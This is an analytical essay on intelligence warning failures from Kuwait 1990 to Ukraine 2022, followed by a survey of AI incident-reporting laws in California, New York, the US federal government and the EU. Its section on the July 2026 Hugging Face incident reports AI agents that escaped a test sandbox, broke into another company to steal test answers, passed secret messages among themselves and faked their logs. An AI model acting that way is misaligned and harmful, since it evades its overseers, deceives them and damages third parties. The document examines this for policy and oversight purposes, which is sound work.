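| 1 August | The DIA and the regional military command report that an invasion is imminent | Saudi Arabia still thinks Saddam is bluffing |

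An official reading these papers on 25 July would have learned that Iraq could probably conquer Kuwait but probably would not try. An official who did not act on them could easily seem distracted, though the fault was partly in the reports.

Allen concluded a week before Iraq invaded Kuwait that the invasion was coming. He told Mitzel, in an interview reported in *When Will We Listen?* (1997), that Iraq had deployed far more troops than it needed to seize Kuwait's share of a disputed oilfield. American intelligence warned the administration on 27 or 28 July that Iraq might invade, according to an Air Force chronology released by the U.S. Department of Defense (1996). But Allen could not persuade President Bush's advisers to trust his evidence over the personal assurances of Arab leaders.

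Arab leaders knew Saddam personally, and many of them thought that one Arab state would not attack another. They also had a stake in the answer because they wanted to settle the dispute without American troops. During that spring and summer, most American allies had worried that Washington would overreact. James Baker, the secretary of state, later wrote that no one could have foreseen a full-scale invasion from a realistic calculation of Saddam's interests. Sherman Kent's office had made the same kind of error in 1962, when it assumed that Khrushchev would not miscalculate.

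General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had more specific doubts. According to *The Commanders*, an account of decision-making at the Pentagon, he regarded the 30 July warning by the DIA's Pat Lang as a personal assessment with no new hard information behind it. Iraq had not moved enough munitions or communications equipment, and no aircraft were in place to support a ground attack. These were reasonable military objections, and new evidence could have answered them. On 1 August Lang sent an urgent message forecasting an attack that night or the next morning, which left almost no time to deploy anything.

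The Americans took some precautions. They sent tanker aircraft to the United Arab Emirates for an exercise, prepared lists of targets and, on 31 July, discussed deployment options with the defence secretary. They could also have made an explicit threat, which would have been easier than sending troops, when Saddam spoke to their ambassador about a week before he attacked. A larger deployment would have needed the consent of Arab governments that did not want it. When Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1961, Britain sent troops at the request of Kuwait's rulers, and no invasion followed. In 1990, by contrast, Kuwait was reducing its own readiness a week before the attack.

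Most of the Americans concerned disbelieved the warning and deferred to leaders who seemed to know Saddam better, so "unwilling" is too strong a word for them. Mitzel argues that Saddam's public speeches alone made an invasion nearly certain by 17 July, but this relies heavily on hindsight. Saddam had spent much of the year threatening Israel and denouncing the United States, yet he attacked neither that summer. Allen said the speeches were not a defining element of his own analysis, which relied mainly on images of the troops.

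The watch levels did not force a decision either. On 1 August the DIA and the regional command went to the highest level, the first time any agency or command had done so before a conflict began. But the scale measured how concerned intelligence staff were and how closely they were watching, and unlike with DEFCON, raising the level did not require any forces to act.

### Remedies and their results

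**Named warning officers.** Allen's office was created in 1979 to remedy earlier failures. He identified the danger and made sure that senior people heard about it, whereas no one could establish that the November 1950 judgement on China had reached anyone senior. But his title did not give him enough standing to outweigh King Hussein and President Mubarak. After the invasion of Kuwait, a task force reviewed the warning system, and in July 1992 Robert Gates, by then Director of Central Intelligence, strengthened the post.

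The Director of Central Intelligence's 1992 order, *Warning*, defined warning as sounding an alarm about events no more than six months away. It required every major agency to have its own warning unit. The warning officer took over the national warning staff and could add his own view when he thought the agencies' joint assessment was incomplete or misleading. But Gates, the director, declined to raise the post's rank, saying he could do so later if its authority proved insufficient.

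Warning reports were to reach the heads of the intelligence agencies quickly, for example within one or two hours of completion. The Director or his deputy then decided whether to send them on to policy officials. This screening was meant to limit false alarms, but it kept one busy person in control of the step from the agencies to the officials who could respond, which was the weakest point of the 1990 system. Allen's experience also suggests that speed was not the main difficulty, since he had a week.

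The agencies had to answer each warning report in writing by the warning officer's deadline. This made it harder for them to ignore a colleague's warning, and would have exposed contradictions like those of July 1990. Gates also wanted to prevent policy officials from dismissing warnings, but the duty to reply applied only to the agencies. As Director, he had no power to demand written answers from the secretary of state or the president.

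He also ordered a review of the system's performance every six months. Reviewers could count how many warnings proved correct, but they would have more trouble showing whether a warning had changed an official's decision. The post and its staff lasted until 2011, so the agencies evidently found them useful for a time, but their survival is weak evidence that they changed decisions.

Joint exercises had the clearest result, though it concerned the response after an attack. The regional command for the Middle East spent 20–28 July 1990 rehearsing the defence of the Arabian peninsula, using a scenario in which Iraq invaded Kuwait. DIA analysts had taken part in similar war games since February. When the invasion came, the command could present military options to Bush the same day, and four days later Saudi Arabia agreed to accept American forces. The exercises had not persuaded officials that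 the attack was coming. Some staff may even have found the real crisis harder to judge while rehearsing a similar one.

Doug MacEachin, who headed CIA analysis from 1993 to 1995, traced the Kuwait failure to an assumption that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, which was so widely held that analysts rarely examined it. He encouraged them to look harder at the assumptions behind their judgements, which gives officials something specific to question. CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014) puts the burden of explaining intelligence on its producers, because policy officials are busy, often serve short terms and may know little about it. This advice is practical, but it accepts that analysts must overcome the mutual distrust Kent had described mostly by themselves.

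Grabo thought officials could do more with a simple question than an analyst could with any amount of research. They could ask for minority views, which in November 1950 would have brought Clubb's argument to their attention. Powell could have done something similar in 1990 by returning his objections to Lang as a list of what he still needed to see. The analysts could then have told him each day what had changed. On 1 August they confirmed that Iraq had moved forward the artillery it needed for an attack.

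## Were surprise attacks failures of decision or of detection?

Charles Allen warned of the invasion of Kuwait a week before it happened but could not persuade President Bush's advisers. Many scholars think most surprise attacks succeed because leaders fail to act on what their intelligence agencies have found. If they are right, a government that fears a surprise attack should worry less about how it collects intelligence than about who reads the reports and how they respond.

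### The argument, step by step

The argument is that signs of an attack were usually present, someone usually reported them, and leaders usually had time to respond, so the failure lay in what leaders believed and did.

Roberta Wohlstetter was a researcher at RAND, an American institute that worked largely for the Air Force. Her *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) examined the information American officials had received before the Japanese attack. She called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals", and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it "noise". As RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her account, the Americans missed the signals amid the noise. This does not put the blame on leaders, because an agency that has a signal in its files but cannot pick it out has still failed to detect the attack.

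Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that people in authority often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and that the major failures came mainly from leaders' psychology. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the crucial mistakes were seldom made by the collectors of raw information, occasionally by the analysts, and most often by the decision-makers who read their work. Betts's explanation was that "policy premises constrict perception, and administrative workloads constrain reflection". He had experienced such a workload as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, when he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his job.

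*Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) draws on the German attacks of 1940 and 1941, Pearl Harbor, Korea and three Arab-Israeli wars. Of these, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 best fits a failure of decision. Stalin had abundant warning of the invasion, but he held back defensive measures because he thought they might provoke it.

Alexander George and Jane Holl extended the argument beyond military surprise in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), which considered crises that develop slowly and give leaders much more time. They argued that early warning was essential to prevention, but that governments could have it and still miss the opportunity. *Warning Without Response*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, traces this "warning-response problem" partly to the fact that warning systems are seldom connected to preventive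 measures.

Betts doubted that reorganising the agencies would help. After the 1973 war, Israelis proposed an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central office for estimates, among other changes. The United States already had a counterpart to each, and its agencies had also failed to foresee the war. Remedies could also conflict. In October 1973 officials disregarded raw signs of war because finished assessments contradicted them. The following year, during the Cyprus crisis, American officials erred partly because they relied on the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis.

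### What hindsight does to the signs

After an attack, it is clear which reports mattered. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1965) found it almost as hard to recall the atmosphere of September and October 1962 as to recreate the weeks before Pearl Harbor, although the missile crisis was less than three years old.

American intelligence reports on the Korean War were much more hesitant than later accounts suggest. The most hesitant was the October 1950 estimate, which doubted that China would intervene in full. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* relays one such later account, that American agencies gave unambiguous warning of the war and leaders missed it because they were pursuing other policies.

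The absence of a signal can also become meaningful in hindsight. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) used Bayes' theorem to re-examine Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted. Anyone building such a model now knows which silence to study, whereas in 1941 a silent fleet might have been in port. Their other conclusion, which depends less on hindsight, is that even low probabilities of attack could have been valuable to decision-makers because the consequences were so serious, and that nobody would have needed to predict the target.

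Disbelief is not limited to leaders either. Ikani reports that on the eve of Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, only 14% of 905 international relations scholars polled considered it likely. Most of them had no policy to protect or ministry to run, so the pressures that Betts described can hardly explain their answers.

### The cases that nobody studies

Historians of surprise attack usually start with the attacks, find a warning that somebody ignored, and conclude that ignoring it was the mistake. Suppose leaders ignore 100 warnings, and attacks follow five of them. A historian who studies only those five attacks will find an ignored warning every time, but will miss the 95 cases in which leaders were right to expect no attack.

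Betts repeats a story about a researcher who served at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year the "worriers and fretters" came to him with predictions of war. "I denied it each time," he said. "I was only wrong twice." His record was excellent, but it was worthless as a guide to whether Britain should have prepared for war in 1914 or 1939. Yet a study of only those two years would make him look foolish and would miss the false alarms he had spared his ministers.

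Successful warnings are also hard to find. If a government learns of an attack and visibly prepares, the enemy may call it off, and the prediction will then look wrong. Other successes stay secret. An analyst can therefore lose credibility after a correct warning, and more easily after a well-reasoned but mistaken one. The Israeli scholar Michael Handel told Betts that General Elazar had rated the danger of war higher in May 1973 than his intelligence officers did. When no war came, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them, and he had less influence with his colleagues in October as a result.

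### Deception

An enemy who plans a surprise attack tries to mislead the victim. INSS's *Strategic Surprise* cites the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, who defines surprise attack as a manoeuvre centred on making the victim misperceive the threat, so that he deploys his forces badly. Egypt disguised its preparations in 1973 as an exercise, and China hid most of its troops in Korea in 1950.

Deception weakens the distinction between detection and decision. A leader who believes a cover story has been fooled, but so have the analysts who passed it on, and the enemy supplied the evidence for it. Deception also works better on people who want to believe it. Stalin wanted to avoid war in 1941, so it suited him to see the German build-up as pressure for concessions. His case still supports Betts, because he had many warnings that contradicted this explanation. Where deception also reassured the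 intelligence agencies, as in Korea, the surprise is poor evidence that leaders were the problem.

### Dahl's comparison of failures and successes

Erik Dahl, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, included the missing cases in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), which compares attacks that succeeded with others that intelligence helped to defeat.

| Type of attack | Warning failed | Warning succeeded |
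|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | Midway, June 1942 |
| Terrorist | American embassies in East Africa, 1998; the attacks of 11 September 2001 | A plot against New York, 1993 |

Before Midway, Navy codebreakers worked out that Japan meant to seize the atoll, and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, believed them and had three aircraft carriers waiting. In New York, the FBI had an informer inside a group that was planning bombings and arrested its members before they could carry them out.

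Dahl concluded that success required precise intelligence about the coming attack and decision-makers willing to listen to it, and that more imagination or better analysis mattered less. Leaders often ask for broad strategic intelligence, but Dahl found it generally too vague to create urgency.

Dahl calls precise warning "tactical", which can mislead because a report can give the time and place of an attack and still arrive early. Nimitz had weeks to prepare, so the warning before Midway was strategic, though unusually exact.

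The events of 1962 fit Dahl's finding. John McCone's general suspicion about Cuba convinced few people in two months, while the photographs convinced everyone within a day. But precise warnings often come late. The last American messages before Pearl Harbor may have arrived too late for effective action, and the most exact warnings about Israel in 1973 and Kuwait in 1990 came about a day or less before the attacks. A government that needs several days to mobilise therefore cannot wait for a precise warning before acting.

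Receptiveness is also hard to measure separately from the quality of the evidence. A leader who acts on a report looks receptive and one who does not looks closed-minded, even if the first simply had better evidence. Dahl's recipients also differed in experience and resources. A fleet commander is used to acting on uncertain reports and has ships to move, while officials who must decide whether an unknown group might bomb an embassy have less such experience and fewer ways to respond.

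More recent evidence supports Dahl, with one exception. Proctor (2025) reviewed *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a collection of 16 short studies edited by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, and found that none contradicted Dahl's theory. The exception was in Bergen, where a Russia-connected firm tried to buy a Norwegian company with sensitive technology. General warnings about such purchases had already led to a legal framework for stopping them, and officials used it when specific warnings arrived. The general warning was effective because the response it required was also general, and lawmakers could write a law without knowing which company would be next.

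The studies are brief and rely on public information, so they cannot show in detail what the agencies knew. The example still suggests that, in military warning, a report that war is possible this year can justify settling who would have the authority to call up an army, even though it cannot justify the call-up itself.

### Ikani's five grades

Nikki Ikani's 2025 typology accounts for failures of both detection and decision by grading a warning on three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension covers whether the warning reached the right people, and the political dimension covers whether those people took it seriously and considered a response. Each dimension has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, and complete failure.

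For a warning to succeed fully, decision-makers must receive it while they can still use it, be receptive to it, understand what it predicts and recognise their responsibility to consider a response. This last condition is close to the idea of an obligated decision-maker. A warning can succeed fully even if the government does not stop the attack.

One of Ikani's cases shows why the dimensions need separate grades. In 2015 American agencies knew that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had entered the Democratic National Committee's network, partly because Dutch intelligence had penetrated the hackers' system and a security camera in their corridor. Ikani grades the analysis a full success. An FBI agent called the committee, and the switchboard put him through to the help desk. An employee who later spoke to him doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee took nine months to cooperate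 fully, and Ikani grades the process a significant failure.

The table applies the same grades to the main Cold War cases and later ones. Ikani did not grade these cases, and several of the grades could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Case | Analysis | Process | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, October–November 1950 | Significant failure: agencies thought full Chinese intervention improbable | Significant failure: nobody knew who had read the November judgement | Significant failure: MacArthur kept advancing |
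| Cuba, August to 13 October 1962 | Significant failure: the September estimate judged missiles unlikely | Moderate: McCone reached Kennedy, but key agent reports did not | Moderate: officials restricted flights, then approved the decisive one |
| Cuba, from 14 October 1962 | Near success: missiles found late, warheads not located | Near success: one night's delay | Full success |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Near success: readiness clear, date unknown | Moderate: Helms gave his direct warning on the last day | Significant failure: Johnson misread the signs and had few options |
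| Israel, 1–5 October 1973 | Significant failure: odds of war "lower than low" | Significant failure: leaders did not know most specialists expected war | Moderate: regular forces alerted, reserves left at home |
| Israel, 6 October 1973 | Near success: right day, wrong hour | Significant failure: too late for a full call-up | Moderate: a large call-up after hours of delay |
| Poland, 1981 | Near success: plans known in detail | Significant failure: only a small circle saw them | Complete failure: no response before martial law |
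| Falklands, 1982 | Moderate: danger described in 1981, assessment never updated | Significant failure: nobody put the signs together for ministers | Significant failure: no ships sent in time |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Moderate: the same agencies warned and reassured | Near success: senior officials heard the warnings | Significant failure: only small precautions |

Political reception was worse than analysis in five of the nine rows and better in three, so the record favours Betts but doesn't settle the matter. The three exceptions include the first five days of October 1973, just before the Yom Kippur War, which was one of Betts's own cases. The process column is at least as bad as the columns for analysis and reception. Many of these warnings went wrong between the analyst and the leader, a stage that is easy to overlook when the debate is about detection and decision.

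The typology has weaknesses of its own. Its political grades don't separate leaders who were unwilling to act from those who had few options, so President Johnson, who could do little for Czechoslovakia, receives the same grade as MacArthur, who could have halted his advance. Only someone who knows the outcome can assign the grades, which brings hindsight back in. A warning that led an enemy to cancel his attack would probably receive a poor grade for accuracy.

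### Ukraine, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. American agencies had detected the plan months earlier, so the case is close to a test of how different recipients respond to the same warning.

NATO officials had been worried since April 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine's border. In November, American officials told allies with high confidence that Russia intended to invade and planned to stage pretexts for doing so. The United States also made much of its intelligence public, and the CIA director took the warning to Moscow himself. Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues (2025), in *From "Brain Dead" to Crisis Forum*, interviewed NATO officials about what followed. A new intelligence centre briefed the allies every week on Russian preparations. NATO shared intelligence far more widely than it had during the Cold War.

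Allies still differed in how readily they believed the evidence. Poland and Latvia accepted it quickly. France and Germany had invested years in diplomacy with Russia, so accepting it meant admitting that much of their policy had rested on wrong assumptions. Some allies agreed that the troops were there but asked why Putin would act so plainly against his interests. The intelligence officers could only answer, "This is what we see." Sherman Kent's estimators had asked much the same question about Khrushchev.

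The doubters had other reasons. American intelligence had been wrong about Iraqi weapons two decades earlier, Kabul had fallen unexpectedly fast a few months before, and Ukraine's own government played the warnings down. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to escape overland, which suggests that the disbelief was sincere.

Governments took limited action on the warning. They threatened sanctions, and NATO reinforced its eastern members. Staff at SACEUR's headquarters informally reopened their crisis handbooks but lacked political approval to do much more. The Cipher Brief points out that the heaviest sanctions and most of the increase in lethal aid came only after Russian troops had crossed the border, and calls the episode a "consumer problem". Ikani counts the American warning as a success because the Biden administration fully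 accepted it.

The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different stages, but The Cipher Brief's is too simple. NATO had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, and its members wanted to avoid a war with Russia, so not sending troops was a deliberate choice. The agencies had also badly misjudged the likely course of the war. One official told Sweijs and colleagues that the prediction that Kyiv would fall within 72 hours slowed NATO's response, "because nobody thought Ukraine had a chance". Even an official who is certain of an attack will see little benefit in sending weapons he expects to be lost within days.

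NATO approved its readiness plans within eight hours of the invasion, according to one senior officer. Another official recalled that this gave the military no new authority and that the alliance did little of material importance in the first weeks. These recollections are anonymous and made with hindsight, and they disagree about how far the allies had reached consensus by late January. But they agree that many allies had the same briefings and drew different conclusions. This supports Betts better than most of the older cases do, because poor detection of the attack cannot explain why the allies' conclusions differed.

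### When blaming leaders explains something

The argument's strongest claim is that collecting more intelligence will not prevent surprise if the recipients distrust the source, find the event implausible or have no response ready. The cases of Ukraine, Poland in 1981 and the Soviet Union in 1941 support this.

The argument explains much less when what leaders heard was weak or contradictory, as it was for Truman in 1950 and General Powell in 1990. Blaming their disbelief shifts responsibility from analysts to leaders and leaves the poor reporting unexplained. Betts himself described analysis and decision as interacting, and intelligence failure as inseparable from policy failure, because leaders' assumptions influence what analysts look for and analysts' doubts give leaders reasons to wait.

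The case against leaders is clearest where they did not take a limited precaution, such as ordering a flight over western Cuba in September 1962 or calling up a few Israeli reserve units by 5 October 1973. They could have done either without first believing the warning was true.

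## Who is assigned to receive a warning about AI today

As of December 2026, the company that built an AI model usually has the best evidence that it is dangerous. Governments that want warning about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, must get it from a few private firms or from outsiders who study their products. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws to obtain such warnings, while the US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. The recipients have very different powers, and nearly all of them can legally choose not to act on a warning.

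### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that OpenAI had been testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a computing environment without internet access. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, apparently without anyone having instructed them to.

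Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. It limited the investigators to 18 days in June and July, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded.

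The first public warning therefore came from the victim, and most of the later detail came from the company responsible or from people it had given access.

### California's emergency office

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers have 15 days to report. If there is an imminent threat, they have 24 hours and must tell law enforcement. Members of the public may also report incidents through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

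On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told state lawmakers that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold". The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. For example, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

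Arnold and Llerena considered each condition in July. They thought the incident arguably involved deception, though it was not yet known whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. An increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to show, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The investigators reported the faked logs in late August, after Snow had spoken. That finding strengthens the case for deception but does little to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

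A company may therefore have to judge how dangerous an incident was before it knows whether it must report it. Yet a report takes little effort. The statute, as published by CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. Weak evidence should be enough to justify filing one, just as a small chance of finding missiles justified a reconnaissance flight over Cuba. The office's spokesperson replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair concern about minor breaches, but not about hundreds of agents attacking another company.

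Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Most incident reports would describe harm that had already occurred. These summaries come closer to strategic warning because they cover what might happen.

Under SB 53, the emergency office must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. It may forward them to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain them through records requests, and that even the copies sent to politicians may omit what companies call trade secrets. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code also requires the office to report to the Legislature every year from 1 January 2027. The law does not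 let the office stop a test or restrict a model. The attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks the law, but penalties for failing to report do not reduce the danger.

It is hard to tell how well companies are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model.

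California's leaders responded to the summer's events, but the warning had not reached them through the emergency office's channel. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the hack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November his office announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A week earlier, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) had still listed adequate reporting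 of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also enacted incident-reporting laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. It also announced a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

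New York will receive reports sooner than California does, but not necessarily about more events. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside all of their laws.

They also found that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies report about their internal use of models. Companies have good reason to want confidentiality, since the reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. But state agencies often lack the expertise and authority to handle a national security threat, so the federal government would probably have to lead. A warning that officials in Illinois could not share would be nearly as useless as the plans for martial law in Poland, which only a small circle in Washington saw in 1981.

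### The federal government

The federal government has no comparable reporting law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could ask the government whether a model under development should count as a "covered frontier model" because it can carry out cyberattacks. They could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

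The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The order provides for consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, but does not mention the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main federal office for testing frontier models. A CAISI finding that a model is dangerous would be a warning from the government's own specialists, but the order does not require anyone to act on it.

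The order specifies what officials must build, but not what they must do if a test goes badly. It also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or government clearance of new models. Because the period of access comes before a planned release, a company could use a model internally for months without showing it to the government. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased.

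The order does prepare a response to software flaws. It directed the Treasury secretary and security agencies to form a clearinghouse to check newly discovered vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. Companies take part voluntarily here too, but a warning about a flaw at least leads to a known remedy. The order has no equivalent for a warning that a company is losing control of a model.

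Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed an accord with Trump in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. This accord too is voluntary. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), said it effectively leaves the companies to police themselves.

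On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

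This gives the task force the direct route to the president that many Cold War warning officers wanted. Clayton heads the intelligence agencies, as the Director of Central Intelligence did when he carried warnings to the White House. But Trump said the group's main job was to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. It is supposed to consult companies, public interest groups, religious organisations and others, but this does not require any of them to report a danger. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have.

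If Clayton did bring Trump a grave warning, everyone would expect the president to make a decision but no rule would require one, as with his Cold War predecessors. His authority to act would be less certain than theirs, because Eisenhower or Kennedy could order his own bombers to disperse, while Trump would have to find legal grounds for ordering a private company to stop using its own model.

### A channel to Beijing and a committee in London

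After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The announcement appears to have included no public rules on who may use the channel, what counts as an incident or how quickly the other side should reply.

Unlike the others, such a channel carries a warning to a foreign government. Its most obvious use would be to explain an incident before the other side mistook it for an attack. After the false alarm of November 1979, Leonid Brezhnev had to write to President Carter to say how dangerous he thought it had been. With a working channel, that exchange might happen days sooner. But neither leader could give orders to the other country's companies, so if a warning required a response in both countries, each government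 would still have to make its own decision.

In Britain, the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A prime minister and senior ministers can decide for the whole government and direct its departments, and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, could give them evidence. However, the government could compel a company to act only under a power that Parliament had already granted.

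The committee is too new to have a record. Britain also had a suitable committee of ministers in 1982, but it did not discuss the Falklands that year until the day before Argentina invaded. Burnham's committee will be of little use for warning unless someone has the job of putting urgent evidence on its agenda. The government has not announced that anyone has this job.

### The European Union's qualified alerts

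The European Union has the most complete procedure. Its AI Act applies special rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause harm across the Union. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, advised by a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission has recruited 60 panel members and lists alerting the AI Office to systemic risks among their main tasks.

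According to the text in Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), the panel "may" send the office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules. Under the Act's original timetable, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, this provision began to apply on 2 August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face incident became public.

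Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to vote for an alert, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. This will prevent one alarmed expert from starting the procedure, but it may also delay or dilute a warning, as compromise between agencies did in the Watch Committee's reports. The panel also depends on the Commission for confidential evidence. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but under Article 91 the Commission "may" do so and does not have to.

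Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers in response to an alert. Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) gives the text of a later regulation on the panel's work, under which the AI Office "shall" evaluate the alert and "take a decision" on whether to use those powers. The office must process a complete alert within two weeks. If it decides against any measures, it must close the alert.

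The powers in question become stronger in stages:

- **Article 91:** the Commission may demand documents and information from the company.
- **Article 92:** it may evaluate the model itself.
- **Article 93:** it may request that the company reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A company that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

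The two-week limit is less strict than it looks, because the AI Office may ask the panel member who submitted the alert for more information at any time before its decision, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the member answers. Article 19 does not limit how often the office can do this or require it to give the panel reasons for closing an alert. The binding rules let the office close an alert without investigating. An introductory passage of the Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, overstates these rules with the claim that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

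If the AI Office does nothing about an alert, that counts as a decision. It cannot let the alert lapse and later explain that nobody had asked it to choose, as could happen with Kukliński's reports on Poland. However, the duty falls on an institution. In these texts, "AI Office" means the Commission, and Article 19 does not say which official must decide.

Under Article 55, a company that provides a model with systemic risk must also tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code's rule on cybersecurity breaches would probably fit the Hugging Face incident better than anything in the American state laws. But the AI Office does not have to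 reach a formal decision on a company's report, though it may act on it, because Article 19 requires a decision only on alerts from the panel, even when the danger is the same.

No qualified alert appears to have become public, so there is no known case by which to judge the procedure. If the panel had sent one about OpenAI's unreleased model, the AI Office would have had to decide whether to demand documents or begin an evaluation. But the strongest powers, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, are designed mainly for products on the European market, so they might have been the least useful for a model that was still inside the company.

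### Reports, powers and duties compared

| Channel | Who gives the warning | Who receives it, and how fast | What the recipient can order | Must the recipient respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU qualified alert | The scientific panel may, by majority vote | The AI Office; no deadline for sending an alert | Documents, an evaluation, and the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Yes: it must decide within two weeks of a complete alert, but may close it |
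| EU serious-incident report | Providers of models with systemic risk must | The AI Office, without undue delay | The same measures | No duty to decide |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers must; the public may | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; law enforcement within 24 hours if a threat is imminent | No measures against a model | It must review developers' reports, but need not decide on a response |
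| New York, RAISE Act (due to apply from January 2027) | Large developers must | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | No power to recall a model | No duty to decide on a response |
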